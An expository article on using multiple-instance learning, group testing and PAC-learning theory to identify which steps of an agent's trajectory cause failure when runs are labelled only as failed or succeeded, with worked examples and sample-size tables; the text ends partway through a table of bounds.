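# Multiple-instance learning as a model of trajectories labelled only as failed or successful

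## A failed trajectory as a bag of steps

Multiple-instance learning is a form of machine learning for data that come in groups, where each group has a label but the items inside it do not. Researchers call the group a *bag* and each item an *instance*. A program learns from many labelled bags to predict the labels of new bags, or to identify which instances are responsible for the labels. Researchers have applied the method to drug molecules, photographs, documents and medical scans, and also to *trajectories*, the records of what an agent (such as a robot controller or a language model that uses tools) did from the start of a task to its end. A trajectory, or run, becomes a bag of steps, and its label records only whether the run failed or succeeded. The question is when such labels are enough to find the step, or the kind of step, that went wrong.

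The model is appealing mostly because a failed run is easier to label as a whole than step by step. A program can often check whether a task failed (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*), but finding the responsible step takes an expert. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, report that this can take up to several hours for a single failed run and that the resulting labels are ambiguous. The degree of ambiguity seems to depend on the run. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators marked the critical step in each of 486 failed runs. Agreement was almost perfect on tool-use runs of about 29 steps and noticeably weaker on coding runs of about 120.

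### The molecule and the key chain

The model comes from drug research. Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997), in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, wanted to predict whether a molecule would bind to a target site, a pocket in a much larger molecule. Binding depends on shape, and a molecule can take many shapes because some of its internal bonds can rotate. An experiment shows whether the molecule binds, but not which shape did the binding.

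The test data were molecules that human judges had labelled as smelling of musk or not. Smell served as a proxy for binding. One data set had 92 molecules with 476 plausible shapes in total, and the other had 102 molecules with 6,598 shapes, or roughly 65 shapes per label.

Dietterich and colleagues used the example of a locksmith to explain the problem. The locksmith wants to know what shape a key must have to open an office's supply room. Everyone on the staff has a key chain with one key that opens it, but they hand over the whole chain without pointing out the right key, and the locksmith can't get to the door to try the keys. Molecules that don't bind provide information the locksmith lacks, because they are like key chains from people in other businesses, which certainly hold no key that fits.

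In symbols, the observed result for a molecule m is f(m), which is 1 if the molecule is active and 0 if it isn't. Behind f sits a hidden function g, which takes one shape at a time:

f(m) = 1 if g = 1 for at least one shape of m, and f(m) = 0 otherwise.

The learner observes values of f and has to infer g. Maron and Lozano-Pérez (1997) stated the same model in terms of positive and negative bags, and that vocabulary remains in use. The terms read oddly when the subject is failure, because "positive" means that the thing being sought is present. If the aim is to find faults, a failed run is a positive bag and a successful run is a negative one.

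### The standard assumption

To carry the model over to agents, replace the molecule with a run, its shapes with steps, and binding with failure. A step is *faulty* if it makes the run fail and *innocent* if it doesn't. Write y(x) = 1 for a faulty step and y(x) = 0 for an innocent one. For a run B made up of steps x₁ to xₙ, the *standard assumption* is

y(B) = max{y(x₁), …, y(xₙ)}.

Since every label is 0 or 1, the maximum is 1 if any step is labelled 1. The run's label is therefore the logical OR of its step labels, so a run fails if and only if at least one of its steps is faulty. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses this equation for chains of mathematical reasoning.

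Under this rule, a success is much stronger evidence about a run's steps than a failure. If a run of four steps succeeded, none of them is faulty. If it failed, at least one is faulty, and any of the four could be. There are 16 ways to label four steps as faulty or not faulty. A success rules out all but one of these, whereas a failure rules out only the labelling with no faulty steps and leaves 15. For a run of n steps, a failure leaves 2ⁿ − 1. Most of the certain information about steps therefore comes from successful runs.

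Because of the inequality, it matters which outcome counts as positive. Foulds and Frank warn in *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions* that swapping the labels changes what the assumption means. With the labels swapped, one good step would be enough to make a run succeed, which is false of nearly any task worth giving to an agent. Papers on trajectories also differ in which label they treat as positive. In *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025), a bag is a collection of whole trajectories, and it is positive if at least one of them shows the *preferred* behaviour.

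A small example will be useful from here on. Suppose an agent's steps come in six types, A to F, and that every step of a given type is faulty or every one is innocent. Type D might be "delete a file without a backup". In fact only D is faulty, but the observer doesn't know that, and sees only these five runs:

| Run | Steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, D, E | failed |
| 2 | A, B, C | succeeded |
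| 3 | C, D, E, F | failed |
| 4 | A, E | succeeded |
| 5 | B, F | succeeded |

The runs that contain D failed and the others didn't, as the standard assumption requires. The faulty type is *identifiable* from such labels if unlimited data of the same kind would leave only one possible answer.

### Three things one might want to know

An observer of these runs might want to predict whether a new run, such as one with steps A, D and F, will fail. The observer might instead want to label each step of a failed run, marking D in run 3 as faulty and C, E and F as not faulty. A more general aim is to identify the faulty step type, and so learn that D is faulty wherever it occurs. This was the locksmith's aim in working out the shape of the key.

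Knowing which types of step are faulty is enough to label every step and predict every run, but the reverse doesn't hold. *Multiple Instance Learning*, a survey by Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016), stresses that predicting bags and predicting instances are separate tasks, and that mistakes affect them differently. A classifier that flags one faulty step in a failed run predicts that run correctly even if it mislabels every other step, but in a successful run, a single wrongly flagged step makes the prediction wrong. If a classifier wrongly flags one step in every successful run of a hundred steps, its *step-level accuracy* on those runs is 99 percent and its *run-level accuracy* is zero.

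*Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) treats predicting the bag's label as the main goal and finding the "key instances" that trigger the label as a further challenge. In its medical example, a doctor wants a diagnosis for a whole scan and also wants to see the region it is based on. Someone repairing an agent probably has the opposite priorities, because they already know the run failed and need to find out which step to fix.

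### What counts as an instance

So far an instance has been a step, meaning what the agent did or wrote at one turn. In control tasks, the natural unit is instead a *state-action pair*, an action together with the situation in which the agent took it. Burnwal and colleagues learn a risk score for each such pair. Jia and colleagues use the *prefix*, the trajectory from its start up to a given step.

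The choice matters because the hidden function g takes one instance at a time, so each instance must include whatever makes its step faulty. Deleting a file is harmless if there is a backup and faulty if there isn't, so if the instance records only "deleted a file", no function of it can get both cases right. A state-action pair solves this if the state includes the backup. A prefix solves it more thoroughly, since it contains everything the agent has done so far. But the more context an instance contains, the less often the same instance appears in two different runs, and the observer relies on such repeats to apply what a successful run has shown to the steps of a failed one.

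A bag also has no order. Foulds and Frank define it as a multiset, in which an item may occur several times but has no position. Ilse and colleagues further require that the instances have no ordering or dependency, and conclude that a model must give the same answer whatever order the instances come in. In a real trajectory, each step responds to the ones before it, and one mistake can lead to others. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues show a run in which an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12, lands on an irrelevant page, and spends its later steps on failed attempts to recover. Treating this run as a bag discards the order of the steps and the fact that the wrong click led to the failed recoveries.

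Ignoring the order of the steps doesn't affect the run's label, because an OR gives the same result in any order. But order matters for finding the *decisive error*, which Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues define as the earliest step that introduces the error responsible for the failure. A bag has no earliest step, so anyone looking for one has to restore the order, either by including it in the instances, as prefixes do, or by going back to the original log afterwards.

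### What the assumption rules out

Agents often make mistakes and recover from them, but the standard assumption treats every step in a successful run as innocent. Qi and colleagues sampled 50 failed runs and found 381 local errors, more than seven per run. Each run had one critical error, and the agent later repaired 205 of the other 331. These figures don't directly contradict the assumption, because the runs all failed and each had a critical error to account for the failure. But an agent that repairs most of its errors in failed runs presumably repairs some in successful runs too, and under the assumption those errors would be labelled innocent.

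One could try to keep the assumption by narrowing the definition of "faulty". Yeh and colleagues count a step as contributing to failure only if it is erroneous, no later step corrects it, and it contributes to the failure. Under this definition, an error that the agent later corrects is not faulty, so it doesn't violate the assumption. But the label of step 5 can then depend on what the agent did at step 9. Neither a state-action pair nor a prefix ending at step 5 includes step 9, so two steps that look identical in either form can need opposite labels.

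Harmless errors raise the same difficulty. Another 22 of the 331 were never repaired but did not matter. In one, an agent miscounts four search results as two, but no later decision depends on the count. Not labelling that step as an error is reasonable if the aim is to explain this failure, but less so if the aim is to find out what the agent does badly, since the next miscount may matter.

Sometimes a fault counts as harmless only because of what the label measures. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 language models on simulated cases in which an agent has to arrange care for a patient, for instance by getting a new walker ordered and paid for. Of 1,974 runs, 921 reached every required outcome, but 254 of those broke a procedural rule on the way. The most common violation was acting without a necessary permission, such as the patient's consent. If the label records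 only the outcome, more than a quarter of the "successful" runs contain a step that the patient might well call a fault. The paper also reports a stricter grade, which a run passes only if it reaches every required outcome and breaks no rule. Under that grade the 254 runs count as failures and no longer conflict with the standard assumption, so whether the assumption holds depends partly on how the test defines success.

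For the equation to hold, every failed run must also contain at least one faulty step. Some failures have no such step. Qi and colleagues keep a separate category for cases in which the agent acted reasonably but its environment responded abnormally. Other failures build up gradually. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of detecting a traffic jam in a photograph, where each car contributes to the jam but no single car makes one. Similarly, an agent with a limit on its number of actions (150 in BABA-Bench) could run out through many slightly wasteful steps, none of which would cause the failure alone.

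The remaining failures need a particular combination of steps. Foulds and Frank's example is a set of photographs of beaches, deserts and oceans. Sand alone could be a desert and water alone could be an ocean, so identifying a beach requires both. Similarly, an agent might leak customer records by copying them into a folder in one step and making the folder public in another. Either step is fine without the other. If the observer marks the copying as faulty, every run that copies records but keeps them private should fail, and those runs don't. Marking the publishing as faulty creates the same problem for runs that publish a folder without customer records in it, and marking neither step implies that the run with the leak succeeded.

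Yeh and colleagues argue that failures in complex tasks often come from several compounding errors, and that correcting one of them may not rescue the task. The OR rule covers this case when a run contains two faults that are each enough to make it fail, because correcting one leaves the other. This is easy to confuse with a failure that requires two steps together, where correcting either step would rescue the run, which the OR rule cannot express.

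The labels may not be enough to tell whether a failure came from a single step or a combination of steps. Both failed runs among the five above contain E as well as D. Every outcome in the table would be the same if failure required D and E together, and only the standard assumption rules out this reading.

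## A finite list of step types: which faults can be told apart, and after how many runs

Even when the standard assumption holds, the labels on a collection of runs may fit several accounts of which steps are faulty. In the simplest case, the one in the example, there is a finite number K of step types, and an unknown set H of those types is faulty. A run fails if it contains any type from H. Order and repetition do not affect the outcome, so a run can be treated as the set of types that occur in it.

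Real logs don't come with a list of step types, so someone has to decide which steps count as the same. *TrajAudit* (2026), a paper on diagnosing failures in coding agents, describes FAMAS, a method that does this automatically. It reruns a failed task several times, uses a language model to rewrite the steps in a standard form, and clusters those with equivalent meanings. Everything below depends on the grouping being right, since no choice of H is correct if one type includes both faulty and non-faulty steps.

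### Explanations that no run can separate

Two candidate sets are *indistinguishable* if every run that can occur would get the same label under both. More data can't help to choose between them. H is *identifiable* if no other set is indistinguishable from it. A run can occur if this agent has some chance of producing it on these tasks, and such runs may cover only a small fraction of the 2ᴷ combinations of step types.

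Suppose exactly one step type is faulty, and it is either f or g. A run with both types fails whichever is faulty, and a run with neither succeeds, so only a run with exactly one of them can be used to tell which is faulty. If an agent opens a file whenever it edits one, and at no other time, opening and editing always occur in the same runs. In this extreme case of *co-occurrence*, it is impossible to determine from run labels alone which of the two is faulty.

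If several step types may be faulty, the labels may not show which ones are, even when the types sometimes occur apart. Suppose an agent looks up a customer's account before every refund, but also looks up accounts for other reasons. If refunds are faulty and lookups aren't, the labels will reveal it, since runs with a lookup and no refund can succeed. But if lookups are faulty, they *mask* refunds. Every run with a refund then fails anyway, so the labels can't show whether refunds are faulty too.

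Whether the labels are enough can therefore depend on which types are in fact faulty. H is identifiable exactly when two conditions hold:

- every innocent type occurs in some possible successful run;
- every faulty type occurs in some possible run where it is the only faulty type.

If an innocent type occurs only in failed runs, adding it to H changes no label. If a faulty type never occurs without another faulty type, removing it from H changes no label either. In both cases a different set fits the labels equally well. Now suppose neither case holds. Each innocent type then occurs in some successful run, so any set that fits all the labels must leave it out. Each faulty type occurs in some failed run with no other faulty type, so the set must include it to account for that failure. H is therefore the only set that fits all the labels.

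### The five runs, one at a time

The example has six step types, so before any run there are 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of faults, including the empty set. After each run, the observer can cross off the sets that don't fit the result.

| Run | What it shows | Explanations left |
|---|---|---|
| 1: A, B, D, E failed | at least one of these four is faulty | 60 |
| 2: A, B, C succeeded | A, B and C are innocent | 6 |
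| 3: C, D, E, F failed | nothing new | 6 |
| 4: A, E succeeded | E is innocent | 2 |
| 5: B, F succeeded | F is innocent | 1 |

After run 2, the faulty types could be D alone, E alone, D and E, D and F, E and F, or all three. Run 3 rules out none of these, because each includes D or E, and either would make run 3 fail. Run 4 leaves two explanations, D alone or D and F. The only run so far that contains F is run 3, where D is enough to explain the failure, so D masks F. Run 5 contains F without D and succeeds, so D is the only faulty type.

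An observer who knew from the start that there was only one fault could have stopped after run 4. The fifth run was needed only because there might have been a second fault.

If the fault had been E, the observer would have learned less from the same five combinations of steps. Runs 1, 3 and 4 would have failed. The observer would know that E was faulty but not whether D was, because D occurs only in runs 1 and 3, which both contain E. Whether D is faulty would still be identifiable with more data, provided the agent sometimes produces a run with D and without E.

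### Consistency up to an equivalence relation

*Learning from Aggregate Observations* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) treats a more general form of this problem. Each instance in a group has a hidden value, and the learner sees only some function of all the values in the group. In multiple-instance learning, the function indicates whether any instance is positive. In other problems, it could give the average of the values or indicate which of two values is larger.

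Zhang and colleagues call two settings of a model's parameters equivalent if they have the same expected log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model predicts the group observations. An estimate has *consistency up to an equivalence relation* if, as data accumulate, it converges to the set of settings equivalent to the true one, though not necessarily to the true setting itself. They prove that maximum-likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, has this property under mild conditions.

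How much remains unknown depends on what the learner sees. In the regression model, group averages are enough to recover the function that predicts individual values. Comparisons of which value is larger leave an added constant unknown, since adding 10 to every value changes no comparison. If the learner is told only whether two items belong to the same class, it can at best recover the classes without their names.

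For a finite list of step types, the equivalent settings are the indistinguishable sets of faults. If F never occurs without D, for instance, the learner is left with two answers, D alone and D with F. Both predict the outcome of every run this agent can produce, so either one is enough for predicting this agent's failures. But if a developer fixes the agent so that it no longer takes steps of type D, runs with F and without D become possible, and the two answers disagree about whether those runs will fail. An expert's verdict on a single step of type F would also show which answer is right, much as a few direct observations recover the missing constant in the comparison problem.

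The theory assumes that the hidden values are independent given what the learner can see of each instance. Zhang and colleagues warn that this may not hold if the instances in a group tend to be alike. It does hold with a finite list of types, because a step's type determines whether it is faulty. Dependence between steps still matters because it affects how often one of two types occurs without the other.

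### How many runs one fault takes

Identifiability assumes unlimited data. To find how many runs are enough in practice, assume that the runs are independent and that exactly one type, f, is faulty. Suppose also that, for every other type g, a run contains exactly one of f and g with probability at least s, the *separation rate*.

Any run that separates f from g rules g out. If the run contains g without f, it succeeds, so g is innocent. If it contains f without g, it fails, and g can't be the cause. After m runs, then, g is still a suspect with probability at most (1 − s)ᵐ. There are K − 1 types like g, so the probability that at least one of them is still a suspect is at most (K − 1)(1 − s)ᵐ. To keep this below some tolerated error δ, it is enough to have

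m ≥ ln((K − 1)/δ) / −ln(1 − s).

The table applies the formula to 100 types and an error of 5 percent. The run counts here and in the rest of the section are original calculations for an idealised agent, except where the text names a source.

| How the types occur | s | Runs that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| each type independently in half of all runs | 0.5 | 11 |
| each type independently in a tenth of all runs | 0.18 | 39 |
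| f and some other type separated in only 1 run in 100 | 0.01 | 756 |

If every type occurs independently with probability p, the separation rate (the chance that exactly one of two types is present) is 2p(1 − p). This formula gives the first two rows. The third row could describe two types that are both very common but nearly always occur together.

A longer list of types requires relatively few extra runs, because K appears inside a logarithm. With 10,000 types instead of 100, the number of runs needed rises from 39 to 62. Co-occurrence has a much larger effect, since for small s the number of runs grows roughly as 1/s. An agent that follows nearly the same routine on every task therefore provides little evidence about which types of step cause its failures, even over a great many runs.

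### Several faults, and the shortage of successes

If there may be more than one fault, a failed run without g no longer shows that g is not faulty, because g could be a second fault. A simple procedure called *elimination* still works. It marks every type that occurs in a successful run as not faulty, and all the others as faulty. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019) analyse this procedure in *Group Testing* under the name COMP. It never misses a faulty type, but it wrongly marks as faulty any other type that occurred only in failed runs.

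Suppose k of the K types are faulty and each type occurs in a run independently with probability p. A given innocent type then occurs in a run that succeeds with probability p(1 − p)ᵏ: the type has to be there, and all k faulty types have to be absent. By the same reasoning as before, the chance that elimination wrongly accuses at least one innocent type after m runs is at most

(K − k)(1 − p(1 − p)ᵏ)ᵐ.

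With 100 types, p = 0.1 and an error of 5 percent, this gives the following numbers.

| Faulty types | Share of runs that succeed | Runs that suffice | Successes expected among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81 | 73 |
| 5 | 59% | 125 | 74 |
| 40 | 1.5% | about 4,800 | 71 |

The last column hardly changes because each success contains, on average, a tenth of the innocent types, so it takes about 70 successes to cover them all, however many faults there are. With 40 faulty types, the observer needs 4,800 runs to get those successes, because nearly all the runs fail. *TrajAudit* gives a price of nearly one dollar for re-running a task, so the total rises from roughly $125 to $4,800 as the number of faulty types grows. Elimination can't rule out any types without successful runs, and some methods for agent logs have to work without them.

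Fewer runs would be needed if each run were shorter. Aldridge and colleagues note that p(1 − p)ᵏ is largest when p = 1/(k + 1), which is about 0.024 for 40 faulty types. Each run would then contain two or three types instead of ten, 37 percent of runs would succeed, and about 780 runs would be enough. If an agent fails almost every long task, an observer may learn more by giving it short ones.

The figure of 81 runs for one fault is about twice the 39 in the earlier table, partly because it allows for other faults and partly because elimination ignores failed runs. Aldridge and colleagues describe a further step that uses them. If every type in a failed run except one has also occurred in a success, the remaining type must be faulty. In the example, A, B and E are known not to be faulty after run 4, so run 1 proves that D is faulty. Elimination alone would at that point leave both D and F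 as possible faults.

The true set H always lies between these two answers. It includes every type that the failed runs prove to be faulty, and no type that elimination has ruled out. When the two answers match, as they do after run 5, the observer knows H for certain and doesn't need a probability bound.

That certainty depends on the standard assumption. If an agent repairs a mistake and the run succeeds, elimination permanently rules out that type of step as a cause of failure. This wrong elimination may later lead to a contradiction. In the example, a single success containing D would leave run 1 with no possible cause of failure, since A, B and E are also ruled out. Such a contradiction shows that something is wrong with the assumption or the list of types, but not which success was misleading.

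### Choosing the runs

So far the observer has had to take runs as they come. An observer who can choose which step types go into each run needs far fewer runs. The theory of such choices is called *group testing*, and Robert Dorfman founded it in 1943 with a paper on screening American conscripts for syphilis. Testing each man's blood separately was wasteful because nearly all the tests came back negative. Dorfman proposed mixing samples from many men and testing the mixture. The mixture tests positive if at least one man is infected, just as a run fails under the standard assumption if at least one of its steps is faulty.

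Each test has two outcomes, so T tests can produce at most 2ᵀ different patterns. Every possible set of faults needs its own pattern, so 2ᵀ must be at least the number of possible sets. With one fault among 100 types, six tests aren't enough, because 2⁶ is 64. Seven are enough with *binary splitting*, which starts by running half of the types together. If the run fails, the fault is in that half, and otherwise it is in the other. Each later run tests half of the remaining types, until one is left.

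If only one type is faulty, all seven runs can be planned in advance. Each type gets a number from 1 to 100, written as seven binary digits. The first run includes every type whose first digit is 1, the second run every type whose second digit is 1, and so on. Writing 1 for each failed run and 0 for each successful one then gives the number of the faulty type.

Compared with these seven runs, the 11 random ones in the earlier table look quite good. When types already occur independently and often, a careful design saves little. It saves much more when the agent's natural runs rarely separate the suspects, or when faults are common:

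| Faulty types among 100 | Lower limit from counting | Designed runs that suffice | Random runs, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 39 |
| 5 | 27 | 41 | 125 |
| 40 | 94 | 100 | about 4,800 |

The figures of 39 and 7 both assume that the observer knows there is only one fault. For five faults, the 41 designed runs come from repeating binary splitting until a run of all the remaining types succeeds. For 40 faults, the best plan is to test each type by itself. Aldridge and colleagues cite a proof that no method that must be certain of its answer can do better once 36.9 percent of the types are faulty. Testing each type by itself still takes only about a fiftieth of the runs that elimination needs when types occur at random.

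Group testing calls a collection of runs *k-separable* if any two different sets of k faulty types would produce different patterns of failure. The five runs in the example are 1-separable because no two types occur in exactly the same runs, so they would identify any single fault. They aren't 2-separable, because runs 1 to 4 would fail and run 5 would succeed whether the faulty types were A and D or A and E.

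### Two runs that differ in one step

Two runs can be enough to prove that a step type is faulty. Suppose a run that contains D fails, and another run with the same steps except D succeeds. The success shows that none of the shared steps is faulty, so D must have caused the failure. This holds however long the list is and however many other types on it are faulty. If both runs fail, the comparison shows nothing about D, because a fault among the shared steps would make both runs fail whether or not D is faulty.

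In the example, a run with A, B and E would have provided this comparison for run 1. The observer never saw such a run, but runs 2 and 4 together gave the same information by showing that A, B and E are not faulty.

Software engineers have long had a way to search for such pairs automatically. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* describes *delta debugging*, which starts from an input that makes a program fail and one that doesn't. In one case, the Mozilla web browser crashed after 95 recorded user actions. The algorithm split the actions in half and replayed each half. If one half still caused the crash, it discarded the other. If neither did, it tried smaller pieces, as well as the whole sequence with each piece left out. After 82 replays, three actions remained: opening the print dialog, pressing the mouse button on "Print", and releasing it.

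A variant also enlarges the working input while it shrinks the failing one, until the two differ as little as possible. On a line of HTML that crashed Mozilla, this variant needed 7 tests to find a difference of one character. Shrinking only the failing input took 26 tests.

If a single change causes the failure and every test that includes it fails, delta debugging needs at most 2 log₂ n tests for n changes. In the worst case it needs n² + 3n. For 95 actions, that is 13 tests and 9,310 tests respectively. The Mozilla search fell between the two. It couldn't match the best case because the crash needed all three of the remaining actions, and the standard assumption excludes failures caused by a combination.

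A pair of runs therefore proves less when the assumption is in doubt. Replaying the recording without the mouse click shows that the click was necessary for this crash, but not that mouse clicks are faulty wherever they occur. But an experimenter who can choose the runs can test the assumption. For instance, since A and B are known to be harmless together, a run with A, B and D would show whether D causes failure without E.

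### When steps can't be recombined freely

Delta debugging depends on being able to remove parts of the input. This is easy with a recording of mouse clicks but somewhat harder with an ordinary program. Zeller also reduced a C program that crashed a compiler. Two tests were enough to cut it from 755 characters to 188, but reaching 77 took another 731, and many of the deletions produced invalid programs. An agent's steps depend on each other in a similar way, since it can't edit a file it hasn't found or summarise a page it hasn't opened.

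Cheraghchi, Karbasi and colleagues studied a mathematical version of this restriction in *Graph-Constrained Group Testing* (2010). The items are points or links in a network, and every test has to follow a path through it. One motivating case is a computer network with a few congested links, where the only test is to send a packet along some route and see whether it arrives. An agent's runs have a similar form if each step type is a point and links connect the types that can follow each other.

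The number of extra tests the restriction requires depends on the network's *mixing time* T, roughly the number of random moves before the current position no longer depends on the starting point. Cheraghchi and colleagues show that a number of tests proportional to d²T² log(n/d) is enough to find up to d faults among n items. If any item can follow any other, T is 1 and the formula is the usual one for unrestricted group testing. In well-connected networks T grows only about as fast as log n, so the restriction adds fairly few tests. If the walks have to end at a particular point, as the runs of an agent with a fixed goal might, their bound rises to the order of d³ log³ n. *Unconstraining graph-constrained group testing* (2018) reports simulations in which tests on random connected parts of a network did nearly as well as unrestricted tests in most settings.

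These results are only partly encouraging for agents. The networks in Cheraghchi and colleagues' model are undirected, so a walk can retrace its path, but an agent can't undo some steps, such as sending an email. Many agents also have steps that every run must include. If every run begins by logging in and the login step is faulty, every run fails, and no other fault can be detected from the labels.

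Language-model agents add a further difficulty, because changing one step usually changes the steps after it. *FALAT* (2026), a method for tracing agent failures, accounts for this by defining a decisive step in terms of what would happen if the step were corrected and the later steps adapted. Suppose a five-step run fails, but the agent succeeds when step 3 is corrected and it chooses new versions of steps 4 and 5. Under the standard assumption, the success shows that steps 1 and 2 are not faulty, but the fault could be in the original step 3, 4 or 5, because none of these is in the successful run. Knowing that correcting step 3 rescues the run may be enough for a developer, but it doesn't prove that step 3 is faulty.

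Another option is to hold everything else fixed. *Chronicle* (2026) presents a testing tool that runs new code at chosen points of a recorded run and supplies the recorded responses everywhere else. Rerunning the agent rarely reproduces what it did, because a model's output can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, and because tools read outside data that may have changed. Full replay with *Chronicle* reproduced each of six recorded failures identically in 20 repetitions. This isolates the effect of the new code as long as the recorded responses still fit, but if the corrected agent asks for a file that the original never opened, there is no recorded response to supply.

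If the agent instead continues freely after the change, the outcome may differ by chance. Suppose an agent completes a task in 40 percent of its attempts. After a failure, a second attempt with one step changed will succeed 40 percent of the time even if the change makes no difference, so one failure and one success no longer show that the step was at fault. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, dealt with this by restarting coding agents many times from different points in a failed run and estimating the probability of success at each point. A large drop between two neighbouring points suggests that the step between them caused the failure.

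In Shen and colleagues' main experiment, this took an average of 331 restarts per failed run, whereas the idealised argument needs one comparison. Exact replay was possible for only 70 of 94 runs, because the others printed values that changed each time. The method also needs tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, and these were scarce. Given eight attempts at each of 150 tasks, the agent succeeded every time on 77 and never on 28. Only 21 tasks had between two and six successes, and the researchers chose failed runs to study from these.

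## Independent steps: failure as label noise on one side

If there are finitely many step types, one successful run containing a type is enough to show that the type is never faulty. This doesn't work if steps almost never repeat exactly, as when a robot's step consists of its speed and its distance from the nearest wall. The learner then needs a rule that covers new steps, such as "a step is faulty if the robot moves faster than 2 metres per second within half a metre of a wall". Blum and Kalai (1998) showed in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples* that run labels are enough to learn many such rules if the steps are independent. They treated the labels of failed runs as step labels that are sometimes wrong.

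### Probably approximately correct

Their result is about *PAC learning* (short for "probably approximately correct"), a definition of successful learning that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. The learner receives labelled examples drawn at random and produces a rule. The rule is approximately correct if its chance of misclassifying a new example from the same source is below a chosen error ε. Since any random sample might be unrepresentative, the learner only has to achieve this with probability at least 1 − δ. It must do so without knowing how common each kind of example is.

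Suppose a coding agent's step is faulty exactly when it changes more than b lines, and the learner has to find b. For now, an expert labels individual steps. If the learner sets its limit at the largest correct step it has seen, its only mistakes are correct steps between that limit and b, which it labels faulty. The probability that such steps make up more than ε of all steps is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ after m examples, because none of the examples can have fallen in that range. About 600 labelled steps are therefore enough to keep the error within ε = 0.5 percent, with at most a δ = 5 percent chance of exceeding it. The error has to be this small because faults are rare. If 2 percent of steps are faulty, a rule that labels every step correct is already 98 percent accurate.

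### One step from each run

Suppose the expert labels only whole runs. Each run has n steps, drawn independently from one distribution, and each step is faulty with probability q. We pick one step at random from each run and give it the run's label.

If the chosen step is faulty, the run failed, so the label "faulty" is correct. If the step is innocent, its label is correct only if the other n − 1 steps are innocent too, which has probability (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. An innocent step therefore gets the wrong label with probability

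1 − (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹.

This is *one-sided noise*. The label "innocent" is always right, and only the label "faulty" can be wrong.

Because the steps are independent, the chosen step gives no information about the others in its run. A step that changes 5 lines is as likely to get a wrong label as one that changes 50, if neither is faulty. The chosen steps are also a fair sample of all steps. Under these conditions, a learner that tolerates random one-sided noise is guaranteed to work, so it will return a rule for individual steps even though only whole runs are labelled.

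Simon's *PAC-Learning in the Presence of One-sided Classification Noise* analyses minimum one-sided disagreement, a strategy for tolerating the noise. The learner considers only rules that agree with every "innocent" label, and among these it picks the one that contradicts the fewest "faulty" labels. A rule that wrongly flags many innocent steps will sooner or later contradict an "innocent" label and be excluded. A rule that misses many faulty steps may remain, but it contradicts more "faulty" labels than the true rule does. Simon proved that no other strategy can reduce the number of examples needed by more than a logarithmic factor.

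A rule can be much easier to learn when one kind of label is always right. Blum and Kalai give the example of parity functions, which are learnable with one-sided noise but which the usual results for two-sided noise don't cover. Suppose a step is faulty when an odd number of certain settings are switched on, and the learner doesn't know which settings count. Each "innocent" label gives an exact equation stating that an even number of the relevant settings are on, and the learner can solve for those settings once it has enough equations. With noise on both sides, some of the equations may be false, and ordinary equation-solving no longer works.

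The argument covers a wide range of rules. Diochnos, Sloan and Turán (2012) point out in *On multiple-instance learning of halfspaces* that every class of rules known to be efficiently PAC-learnable was also known to be efficiently learnable with one-sided noise, although nobody had proved that this always holds.

### Longer runs, weaker labels

The noise depends heavily on the length of the run. For q = 0.02, the formula gives these values:

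| Steps per run | Innocent steps labelled faulty | Innocent steps labelled correctly | Chance that a random step from a failed run is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 6.0% |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 2.3% |
| 200 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 2.0% |

The third column is the remaining signal, (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, which halves with about every 34 additional steps. In a run of 200 steps, the chance that a step chosen from a failed run is faulty is barely above the 2 percent rate for all steps.

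Length matters less if faults are rarer. An agent with one faulty step in a thousand would still have a signal of 0.82 at 200 steps. The signal depends roughly on the expected number of faults per run, so as tasks get longer, an agent must become more reliable at each step to keep its labels equally informative.

In the coding agent example, if the learner takes one step from each run, the chance of drawing a harmless step just below b with a correct label is ε(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ instead of ε. The table shows how many runs are enough for the same error of 0.5 percent, again with q = 0.02. The figures were calculated for this report and apply only to this rule. The last column is for a learner that uses every step of each successful run.

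| Steps per run | Runs, using one step from each | Runs, using all steps of the successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 |
| 20 | 880 | 45 |
| 100 | 4,400 | 55 |
| 200 | 33,400 | 265 |
| 400 | 1.9 million | 11,100 |

Taking one step from each run keeps the proof simple but discards most of the data. A successful run of 100 steps shows that none of those steps was faulty, and having 100 labels from one run more than makes up for the rarity of successful runs. When runs are 400 steps long, the extra labels are no longer enough, because only about one run in 3,200 succeeds.

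### Bounds for rectangles

Most of the early theory concerns *axis-parallel rectangles*, the rules that Dietterich and colleagues used for molecules. Such a rule sets a range for each of d measurements, and an instance is positive if every measurement is within its range. The rule about the robot's speed and distance is a rectangle with d = 2.

*PAC Learning Axis-Aligned Rectangles with Respect to Product Distributions from Multiple-Instance Examples* (Long and Tan, 1998) gave the first algorithm proven to run in polynomial time. It required independent instances and also independent measurements within each instance, so that knowing a robot's speed would not help predict its distance from the wall. *Approximating Hyper-Rectangles* (Auer, Long and Srinivasan, 2000; first presented in 1997) removed the second requirement and gave a much more efficient algorithm. *Multi-Instance Learning* (Ray,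 Scott and Blockeel, 2007) states the resulting bound. Blum and Kalai then reduced the bound by roughly another factor of n, and *On Learning from Ambiguous Information* (Auer, 1998) combined the two approaches to improve it slightly further.

| Work | Assumed independent | Bound, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Long and Tan | instances, and measurements within each | running time (d⁵n¹²/ε²⁰) log²(nd/(εδ)) |
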